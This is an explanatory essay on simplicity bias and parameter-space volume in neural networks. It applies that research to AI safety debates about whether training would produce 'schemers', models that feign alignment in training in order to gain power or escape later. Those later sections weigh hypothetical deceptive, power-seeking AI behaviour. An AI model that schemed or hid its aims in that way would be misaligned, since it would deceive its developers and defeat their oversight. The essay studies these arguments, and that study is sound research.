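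Using local volume as evidence for simplicity bias can also be circular. If complexity is defined as the negative logarithm of volume, simple networks are more probable by definition. The Boolean experiments avoided this by measuring probability and LZ complexity separately.

### The local learning coefficient

Another measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss gets smaller. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the trained network's by at most ε, then for small ε

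V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the LLC.

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The region is a disc, λ is 1, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is (u + v)² instead, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region is then a strip, λ is 1/2, and the same change in ε makes the area only 10 times smaller. In general, each parameter direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically along it, less if the loss rises more slowly at first, and nothing if the loss stays flat.

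Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved a link between λ and description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender transmits m data points by describing a trained network and then using its predictions to compress the data. They constructed a code for which the message is about λ × log m longer than it would be if the true distribution were known in advance. With λ = 100, a thousandfold increase in data adds about 1,000 bits to this extra length.

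The code gives shorter descriptions to functions that occupy more parameter volume. The theorem therefore makes the connection between volume and compression precise, but it measures simplicity relative to the network's own parameters. It doesn't show that functions with a large volume are simple by a separate standard such as LZ complexity.

They then tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. Over selected stretches of training, the relationship was almost exactly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98.

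This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against training steps gives similar curves. Another quantity that rises smoothly with training might fit almost as well.

The absolute values are also doubtful. Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they call these values unrealistic. In Scherlis and Belrose's result for Pythia 31M, volume scales with the threshold to the power n/2, which would imply an LLC of about 15 million. They suspect that their method misses very flat directions and so overestimates the exponent. The two approaches give values that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

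The usual way of estimating the LLC takes random steps near the trained weights and averages the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) later found, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, that in Pythia-1B these steps moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the method was not measuring the region close to the trained weights. When they confined the steps tightly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected the confinement rather than the loss.

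Ji and colleagues instead measured how steeply the predictions change around the trained weights, one component at a time, on a bracket-matching task. As they increased the precision, the number of directions that counted as constrained kept growing without levelling off. A single local learning coefficient (LLC) may therefore not describe a language model well at any precision researchers can reach.

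The LLC provides little information about the prior because it measures the rate at which volume shrinks, not the volume itself. Two regions with the same λ can differ enormously in the constant c, and therefore in volume. The LLC is better suited to tracking one model through training than to comparing the probabilities of two functions.

### How does the amount of data change the volume?

The poisoning experiment suggests that networks that generalise better have more room around them. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that a network trained on more data can generalise better and yet have less room around it. They trained networks on different amounts of data and estimated the volume of each network's basin, the region around it where the training loss stays below a limit, usually 0.1. They measured this loss on the same small training set for every network.

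On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fitted the 60 images, but the less accurate network had a much larger basin. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. Networks that fitted the small training set and generalised well therefore existed, but they took up so little of parameter space that training on 60 images never found them.

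Adding data shrinks the basins of networks that fit only the small set until they no longer count as solutions. On the image tasks, the largest distance r that the researchers could move from a trained network followed a power law,

r ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples. For the main MNIST network, α was about −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the distance by about a third. That network has about 235,000 parameters, so the estimated volume fell by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Fan and colleagues don't know whether language models follow a similar law.

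These results fit the idea that a prior favours solutions simpler than the true one until the data rule them out. In the Boolean experiments, networks at weight scale 1 also tended to learn functions simpler than the target. But Fan and colleagues did not weight their volumes by the distribution of initial weights, so they did not measure probabilities under the prior. They report that 50 random directions gave the same trends as 500, so the measurements are repeatable, but both samples could miss the same rare directions.

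On two other tasks, separating points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, the networks that training found did not always have the largest basins. Fan and colleagues suggest that training may find small basins if there are enough of them, because their total volume can exceed that of one large basin. They did not count the basins, so this remains a conjecture.

The arithmetic task also produced grokking, or delayed generalisation. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed, while the basin shrank steadily. Fan and colleagues cite other research showing that networks became more compressible during grokking. A network can therefore move towards a simpler solution while its local volume falls, so a small local volume is not reliable evidence that a model has learned something complex.

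## Are real image and language tasks simple in the required sense?

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target function is simple by the same standard. Researchers could set the complexity of the Boolean targets, but they have to measure the complexity of real tasks. The measure also has to reflect what is easy for the network to learn, since a rule with a short description, such as parity, can still be hard for it.

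### How well do real labels compress?

Goldblum and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. A trained classifier gives each possible label a probability p, and a method called arithmetic coding can then record the correct label in about log2(1/p) bits. The recipient also needs the classifier, so

total bits = labels, given the classifier + compressed weights + program code.

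For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a plain list of their labels takes about 166,000 bits. The classifier's program code takes about 20,000 bits. If encoding the labels with the classifier took 0.7 bits each, they would add another 35,000. The weights could then take about 111,000 bits before the whole description became longer than the plain list.

To keep the weights short, the team trained each network along only a few hundred or a few thousand random directions in parameter space and rounded the results. They used convolutional networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fully connected networks on tables of data. They balanced the classes in the tables so that a single common label couldn't account for the compression. The descriptions were much shorter than plain lists for both image datasets and most of the tables.

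Random labels would almost never compress like this. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible lists of labels, so the chance that any method could shorten a random list by 100 bits is below 10^(−29). But a dataset in which half the labels followed a simple rule and half were random would also compress well, so the result rules out pure noise without showing that the labels are simple. Goldblum and colleagues note that their figures are upper limits and that the shortest descriptions are probably much shorter.

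The estimates of P(S) by Valle Pérez and colleagues offer a measure that depends on the network, because a code based on the prior needs log2(1/P(S)) bits for the labels. Converting their estimates for 10,000 images in two classes gives:

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Fully connected network | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,100 bits | 2,700 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,800 bits | 3,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
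| CIFAR-10 | 9,600 bits | 10,500 bits | 10,000 bits |

By this standard, the digit and clothing labels are simple for both networks, but the CIFAR-10 labels are about as complex as random labels. This doesn't conflict with the result of Goldblum and colleagues, who used all ten classes and a different architecture.

### Image networks on tables of data

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a network designed for one kind of data suits another. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained a convolutional network to predict the row's class. Convolutional networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these images, which pixels were next to each other had no meaning.

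The networks still performed well, and the team calculated a limit on their error from the length of their compressed descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the description length in bits and n is the number of training examples. With K = 5,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root adds about 13 percentage points to the training error. With a million examples it adds about 4. The limits were close to the errors the team measured on new rows, so the short descriptions are enough to explain most of the networks' performance.

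This is good evidence that the tables have short solutions and that an image network can express them. It is weaker evidence that such a network is biased toward them, because the team had confined training to a small set of directions, which excluded most of the complicated solutions in advance.

### Tasks on which the bias hurts

Teney and colleagues, whose random ReLU networks nearly all computed simple functions, also trained networks on a task that doesn't suit this bias. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network had to add them up, divide the sum by M, and report whether the remainder was at most M/2, with M set to 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller M, the correct answer switches more often as the sum increases, so the target has a higher frequency.

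A four-layer ReLU network solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two, it could reach 100% accuracy on the training examples but failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions once the team tuned a constant that multiplies the signal before each activation. A larger constant biases these networks toward more complex functions, and the best value rose with the target's frequency. Some activations failed at every setting, so matching the overall level of complexity wasn't enough.

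All three versions have equally short descriptions, apart from the value of M. The ReLU network failed because the answer changes so often, which is further evidence that it is biased towards smooth functions more than towards short programs.

In another experiment, networks could rely on either a simple rule or a more complex one. Teney and colleagues added a strip of uniform brightness, which they call the colour, to images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to output a number proportional to the digit. The colour also indicated this number, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. They then tested the networks on images in which only the digit or only the colour matched the answer.

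The networks relied on the colour when the constant before the activation was small, which made the simplicity bias strong. They used the digit most at an intermediate value, and their accuracy on it fell again at higher values. The colour rule was a reasonable choice because it was simple and nearly always right on the training data. It failed only because the connection between colour and digit didn't hold in the test images. A simplicity bias can therefore lead a network to a simple rule that is in the data but isn't the one people wanted.

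### Learning the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, another team led by Teney looked for the best bias for each task by learning the activation function. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight segments, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. Each round started from new random weights so that the activation would work for more than one network.

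On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a curve close to GELU, which many transformers already use. This suggests that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification well.

The result changed when the networks had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for the digit 7, instead of a separate score for each class. The team rounded the output to the nearest class number and measured the accuracy:

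| Images | ReLU | Activation learned for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The images and classes were the same as before, so the difficulty came from the form of the answer. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, sandals are class 5, shirts are class 6 and sneakers are class 7. If a network's output changes smoothly from sandals to sneakers, it has to pass through the number for shirts. So how simple a task is for a network depends partly on how people encode it.

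On 16 data tables, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activations did as well as the trees. Tables often contain features such as the day of the week, where a small change in the number can change the correct answer abruptly. The best level of complexity varied between tables. These results are compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' results, because a simplicity bias can explain why a network does much better than chance on a table even if a network with a weaker bias would do better.

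The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 13. A single activation function learned on all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since the search for this function used examples from the same tasks.

### Do different image tasks need different amounts of bias?

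Chang and colleagues asked the same question about their CLIP models, using rounded ReLUs to strengthen the bias and training the models further on CIFAR-10. The version built on ResNet-50 had these accuracies:

| Test | Original ReLU | Slight rounding | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer sets of similar photographs | 90.7% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions | 79.7% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
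| Images altered by an attacker (the PGD method) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

A stronger simplicity bias slightly improved performance on ordinary photographs but made it much worse under PGD attacks, which use the network's gradients to find small pixel changes that produce a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting such changes takes more complex boundaries between classes. Rounded activations may also give the attacker more useful gradients. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the vision transformer showed a similar trend when the team scaled its normalisation weights instead.

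Chang and colleagues also trained the models on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from wildlife cameras. The two ResNet versions did best with slight rounding, and the transformer did best with a weaker bias than it started with. They think that recognising animals in these larger, more cluttered images depends more on fine detail. Many of the differences on ordinary photographs are only about one percentage point, so they could be partly due to chance. The drop under attack is too large to be chance, so no single amount of simplicity is right for all image classification.

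### How the preferred rule changes with more data

The best rule can also depend on the number of examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the labels:

total bits = L + N × c.

L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label given the rule's prediction. A more complex rule has a higher L, so it is worth using only if it reduces the total bits for the labels, N × c, by more than it increases L.

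Suppose that half of the digits in a dataset belong to class 0 and half to class 1. The digit's shape always determines the class, and its colour indicates the class correctly 75% of the time. A label then costs 1 bit without any rule, 0.81 bits with the colour rule and nothing with the shape rule. If the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,000, the totals are:

| Examples | No rule | Colour rule | Shape rule | Shortest |
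|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 2,000 | No rule |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 | 2,000 | Colour |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | 2,000 | Shape |

The shape rule replaces the colour rule at about 2,400 examples (1,950/0.81). The switch comes later when the shortcut is more reliable. If the colour were right 90% of the time, each label would take 0.47 bits to encode under the colour rule, and the switch would come at about 4,200 examples.

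Bayes' rule leads to the same calculation if the prior falls as 2^(−L). Each bit a rule saves in encoding the labels doubles its probability relative to the others, so enough data can overcome any fixed preference for the shorter rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits with small ReLU networks. They needed a value of L for each rule, and they estimated it from how quickly a network learned that rule by itself:

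L ≈ sum over examples of (loss on the next example − final loss).

This method, called prequential coding, gives a low L to a rule that a network learns from a few examples. The team predicted the dataset size at which networks should switch from one feature to another, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes to find where they actually switched. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

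The agreement partly follows from how the team measured a rule's length, which was by how fast the same kind of network learns it. Networks would be unlikely to use a feature long before they had enough data to learn it. But the test does show that learning speeds measured on each feature separately predict which one a network will use when both are available.

More data doesn't always lead to the rule people want. In another version of the task, the digit gave the right class only 85% of the time. Colour was linked to class in one way in half of the images and in the opposite way in the rest, and a pattern at the edge of each image showed which link applied. Using the pattern meant memorising 100 random arrangements of pixels. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digit, but with more data they switched to the pattern, which would be useless on images from other sources.

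### Is next-token prediction simple?

Part of next-token prediction is impossible to learn. After "She ordered a cup of", the next word might be "tea" or "coffee", and no rule can always tell which. This noise adds the same number of bits per token to every rule's score, so it cancels out when Marty and colleagues compare rules and doesn't make the task complex in the relevant sense.

Facts are different, because many don't follow from anything shorter. Suppose that a poet's birthplace takes 40 bits to store and saves 8 bits each time the text mentions it. Storing it shortens the total description if the text mentions it more than five times. As the collection of text grows, more facts pass this threshold, so the best description keeps getting longer. Sub-tasks such as translation and arithmetic also add length, though less than they would separately, because they can share vocabulary and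 grammar.

Text can be highly compressible even though the rule behind it is very long. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights of 16 bits each and is trained on a trillion tokens. If it encodes each token in 5 fewer bits than word frequencies alone would allow, it saves 5 trillion bits in total. Its weights take up 160 billion bits, about 3% of the saving. But a 160-billion-bit rule is not simple in the way that a short Boolean formula is.

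Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress a large set of Amazon reviews. The result took up 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes when they shuffled the data first, so the order of the text clearly contains a lot of structure. But the 393 megabytes include both the regularities and the unpredictable parts of the text. Compression alone can't separate the two, so the comparison doesn't show how long a rule a model would need.

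Prequential coding could come closer, because subtracting the final loss removes the noise. Marty and colleagues used only small networks because they had to train a new one for each dataset size. A language model that reads its training text only once doesn't need this retraining, because its loss on each new batch before learning from it gives the batch's code length.

It would be useful to measure how the estimated length changes with the amount of text. If a fixed, short rule explained everything predictable, the estimate would level off once the model had learned it. Suppose instead that the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the amount of text and b is between 0 and 1. Adding up this avoidable loss over the text gives a length proportional to N^(1−b). With b = 0.1, ten times as much text makes the description about eight times longer. Language models'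 losses typically fall gradually in this way, so next-token prediction probably involves a long series of regularities that become worth learning one after another, rather than one short, complete rule.

A prequential estimate measures how easily a particular network learns the text, which depends on SGD and feature learning as well as the prior. To test whether ease of learning reflects description length, researchers could scramble the tokens in each passage with a fixed cipher and train the same kind of model on the result. The cipher adds only a few lines to the shortest description of the text. If the estimate rose by far more than that, the original text would be easy for the model to learn partly because of how people arrange words, and not only because it has a short description.

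## What does the gap mean for claims about modern language models?

The networks in the Boolean experiments started from random weights and trained until they classified every example correctly. In pretraining, a language model instead learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, most of which it usually sees only once. Its predictions never become perfect, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each of these differences limits what the prior over random networks can explain.

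### From an exact fit to a trillion tokens

Bayes' rule multiplies a function's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability that the function would produce the training data. In the Boolean calculations of Mingard and colleagues, the likelihood is 1 if the function gets every training label right and 0 otherwise, so the relative probabilities of the functions that fit the data depend only on the prior.

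A language model gives probabilities, so its likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and the model's average loss is ℓ nats per token, this product is e^(−Nℓ). For two functions f and g,

P(f|S) / P(g|S) = [P(f) / P(g)] × e^(N × [ℓ(g) − ℓ(f)]).

The data rarely rule out a function completely. As the text grows, the ratio of the priors stays fixed, while even a small difference in loss matters more.

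Suppose that, on a text of 10^12 tokens, f's loss is one millionth of a nat per token lower than g's. A model could gain that much by giving one token in a million about 2.7 times the probability. Over the whole text, the advantage adds up to a million nats, or about 1.4 million bits. If the prior falls as 2^(−K), g would have to be 1.4 million bits shorter than f to be as probable as f given the text. The Zipf curve for seven-input functions spans only 128 bits from the most probable function to the least.

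The prior could still matter on this scale, because descriptions of language models are long too. The local-volume estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, and 1.4 million bits is about 0.1% of that.

The formula also assumes that the learner gives every token its full weight, but a single noisy pass of SGD may not. In a batch of four million tokens, only about four would favour f over g, and noise from the others could hide their effect. If training responded as though the text were a thousand times shorter, the threshold would fall to about 1,400 bits. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with Bayesian sampling in 2020, but they kept only networks that fitted the training set exactly, so their results don't show which threshold is closer for a language model.

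Training in a single pass also changes what simplicity bias needs to explain. It was meant to explain why a network that could memorise its training data does well on new data. When a model sees most text only once, its loss on each new batch already measures how well it does on new text, so there is little difference between training and test performance to explain. That leaves the question of why the loss on new text falls as quickly as it does. The prior and feature learning may both be part of the answer.

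### Starting from a pretrained network

If all of training followed Bayes' rule, its order wouldn't matter. The probability of a function would be proportional to

P(f) × P(text | f) × P(fine-tuning examples | f).

Fine-tuning usually reduces the loss on the new examples alone. The model can still use English afterwards because its training started from the pretrained weights. A random network that happened to fit only the fine-tuning examples would almost certainly be unable to use English. The relevant starting point is therefore one particular pretrained network, and the prior over random networks matters only because it influences pretraining.

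For reinforcement learning, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point to a known connection with Bayes' rule. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence. The best result under such a penalty is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model gives response A with probability 90% and response B with probability 10%, that only B earns a reward of 1, and that β is 0.25. The factor for B is e^4, or about 55, and its new probability is 86%.

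The old probabilities in this formula act as a prior over the responses of one model, which learned those probabilities from text. P(f) is a prior over the functions that random networks compute. Measuring P(f) in small networks therefore gives no direct information about the prior in this formula.

Fine-tuning several copies of one model can also give different results. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes experiments where researchers repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on the same data. On other tasks, some copies behaved almost identically and others very differently. Hubinger treats this as evidence that the path of training matters. But Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that the result is also compatible with SGD acting like random sampling, since each run would then be a separate draw. The experiments show that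 training data does not always determine how a model behaves on other tasks, but they don't show what else determines it.

### What decides behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

When two functions have exactly the same training loss, the exponential factor is 1 however long the text is, so only the ratio of their priors remains. The two functions can still behave very differently in situations the training data don't contain. If training follows the prior at all, the prior has the most influence on the choice between such functions.

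The Boolean tests provide little evidence about such situations because Mingard and colleagues drew the training and test inputs at random from the same 128 strings. Each test string has seven neighbours that differ from it in one digit. With 64 training strings, an average of 3.5 of those neighbours are in the training set, and fewer than 1% of test strings have none there. A network can therefore often predict the output for a test string from the outputs for similar training strings.

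Training only on strings that begin with 0 and testing on strings that begin with 1 would be a closer analogy to an unfamiliar situation. The rule "copy the second digit" and the rule "copy the second digit, but reverse it if the first digit is 1" give the same output on every training string but opposite outputs on every test string. Both rules have short descriptions, so a general preference for simplicity would not help much in predicting which one a network will learn.

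A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a similar case in a video game. Researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. The formula would predict this result, because a few examples that separate two rules can outweigh a moderate preference in the prior. However, developers can add such examples only for situations they anticipate.

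### What do the proponents claim?

Foundation models are large pretrained models, such as GPT-4, that developers adapt to many tasks. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in these models to preferences that the optimiser adds during training, and say only that the initial simplicity bias may also play an important role. They expect feature learning to help explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, but say that researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how it works.

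Mingard and colleagues mention possible links between simplicity bias and compression in language models, but only as a direction for research. Anyone who says that language models work because random networks prefer simple functions is therefore claiming more than these researchers do.

### Would training favour a model that only appears to be aligned?

The same evidence is used in debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Carlsmith's report is about "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimates that a goal-directed model that understands its own situation has about a 25% chance of being a schemer if it is trained by standard methods.

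A schemer and a model that shares its developers' aims could behave identically throughout training, so their training losses would be equal. Something other than the data would then have to determine which one training produces, which is why people on both sides look to research on inductive bias.

In one of two possibilities Hubinger considers, training reaches much the same result whatever route it takes. The main evidence offered for this includes Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling, which Hubinger takes to mean that a Gaussian prior on the weights explains most of the inductive bias. One can then ask which kind of model is simplest and fastest, rather than follow training step by step. This argument has little support unless the small-network result holds at scale.

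In the other case, the order in which a model learns things affects the result. A model might first learn a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins, and later come to understand how its training works. Hubinger argues that extending the goal into the distant future would then be an easy change that improves performance, because the model would have a reason to do whatever training rewards. This argument depends on how gradient descent changes a model's goals, which no experiment on seven-input functions has tested. It doesn't use the Boolean results.

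Carlsmith regards the sampling result as only weak evidence that the route training takes doesn't matter, and guesses that it does matter. He also thinks scheming is more likely if it does. On this view, finding that the sampling result fails in large networks would not be reassuring.

### Counting goals, functions and weights

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes a common form of argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to scheming, the argument is that a non-schemer needs quite a specific goal to do well in training. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to want gold coins, the reward itself, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else, because doing well in training could help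 it get any of these. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so SGD will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it treats every individual model as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is a poor guide to where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Even an enormous imbalance might not matter. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, but each training step could halve the possibilities, a hundred steps would be enough to offset the imbalance.

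Carlsmith finds a looser version persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. This version doesn't need the Boolean result, because it assumes no knowledge of which models SGD tends to produce. It is still a reason to investigate, but it can't support a particular probability.

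Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10^8 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training problems. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to other problems, yet the network generalised to new ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that we shouldn't expect training to produce one kind of model just because there are more models of that kind. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

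This reply relies only on the observed success of trained networks, so it would hold even if large networks had a quite different prior from small ones. It refutes any argument that treats all functions that fit the data as equally likely. But it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. The new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems, whereas a schemer would behave differently only when it saw a real chance to gain power. One commenter on the essay also objected to the claim that deep learning generalises in the way humans want. When a model generalises badly, developers often change the data and try again, so its eventual success partly reflects their choices.

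Hubinger answered that one should count the ways of implementing a function rather than the functions themselves. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Many functions fit those points but continue the pattern wrongly, and only one function is the line. However, a great many programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing. The prior over functions works the same way, since P(f) adds up all the parameter settings that compute f. Counting parameter settings can therefore predict that networks will generalise.

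This repairs the counting argument, but the argument now depends on the small-network result. It works for language models only if simple functions fill much more of a large network's parameter space than complex ones do, and training favours the functions that fill more of it. Critics in the same discussion saw no reason why conclusions about programs should apply to neural networks, which have a fixed size and structure.

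In a later comment, Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. A short description leaves spare bits, and each way of filling them counts as another model. An invented example shows how much depends on the strength of the bias. Suppose a non-schemer takes 100 bits to describe, while a schemer takes 110 bits for its planning and 80 for its goal. The goal can be anything, so there are 2^80 schemers of 190 bits each.

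| How the prior falls | The non-schemer | All schemers together | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 2^(−K) | 2^(−100) | 2^80 × 2^(−190) = 2^(−110) | The non-schemer, by a factor of about 1,000 |
| As 2^(−0.8K) | 2^(−80) | 2^80 × 2^(−152) = 2^(−72) | Schemers, by a factor of about 250 |

If the bias is modestly weaker, the answer reverses, for the same reason that tanh networks at weight scale 8 mostly compute complex functions. Nobody has measured how steeply the prior falls for image classifiers or language models, and the lengths in the example are guesses, so we can't tell from the Boolean results which side a count over weights would favour.

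### Does a simpler goal give schemers an advantage?

According to the simplicity argument, SGD is biased toward simpler models, and schemers can have simpler goals because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of this advantage. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world whether or not it schemes, so a schemer saves parameters only by pointing to a simpler concept as its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most about 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

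Carlsmith concludes that the advantage of simplicity is probably very small. That is right if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other work, because 50 spare parameters would hardly improve the performance of a trillion-parameter model. This version of the argument for simplicity doesn't need the Boolean result.

The conclusion changes if the choice between models with equal training loss follows a prior that falls as 2^(−K). A model with a description 50 bits shorter would then be 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable. The small-network result would have to hold at scale for those 50 bits to be decisive rather than negligible.

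Even then, the simplicity advantage would matter only if the training losses were almost perfectly equal. Fifty bits are about 35 nats, so over 10^12 tokens a difference of 3.5 × 10^(−11) nats per token would cancel the advantage. Schemers would also have to do extra reasoning, for example to check whether they had a safe opportunity to escape. Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of this reasoning to outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal.

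If training very strongly favoured simple goals and the path it took didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest. Carlsmith doubts this, and expects a schemer's goals to have some connection with its training.

### Which kind of simplicity?

The simplicity argument also depends on large networks favouring functions with short descriptions, not just smooth functions. Forum discussions have often blurred this distinction. Flint (2021), in *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, summarised the research as showing that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity fill more of the parameter space. Flint's example of a low-complexity function was one that computes whether the number of black pixels in an image is even, but this is the parity function, which large random networks almost never compute.

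A reader objected that the experiments had used a rather different measure and that the description was misleading. Mingard agreed in the comments that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure. Flint added a note about the objection and wrote in a new section that the experiments were small and might not carry over to larger networks. Belrose later wrote that she would be "shocked" if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. If the two are unrelated, the fact that a schemer's goal can be described briefly gives little reason to expect training to find it.

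Belrose and Pope, by contrast, use the preference for smooth functions to argue against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This argument also relies on extending results from small or untrained networks. Language models routinely learn that a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so an initial preference for smoothness doesn't prevent abrupt changes that the data reward. A real opportunity to escape might also differ from a training example in thousands of tokens, and smoothness over one or two changes is weak evidence about inputs that far apart. The argument may still count slightly against scheming, since ordinary training data wouldn't reward this change in behaviour.

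Hubinger has argued that larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, on the grounds that they generalise better and that a learner generalises well to the extent that it favours simple explanations. This uses generalisation as evidence for the bias that is supposed to explain it. It also conflicts with Peleg and Hein's finding that, in small networks, the benefit of width came from SGD, not the prior.

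### The prior after pretraining

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger wrote that deceptive behaviour is unlikely in models trained only to predict text, and that the main worry is deceptive behaviour that arises after pretraining. If so, measurements on random networks concern the wrong starting point, because the risk depends on which behaviours a pretrained model can already produce and how easily further training can strengthen them. These depend heavily on the training data, since text written by people contains many examples of both honesty and deception.

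Researchers could study this more directly by fine-tuning many copies of a pretrained model on the same examples, with different random seeds, and counting how often each kind of behaviour appears in situations the examples don't cover. This would resemble the Boolean experiments, but start from a pretrained model instead of random weights. As in those experiments, a count from a few hundred copies would almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears in one run in a million.
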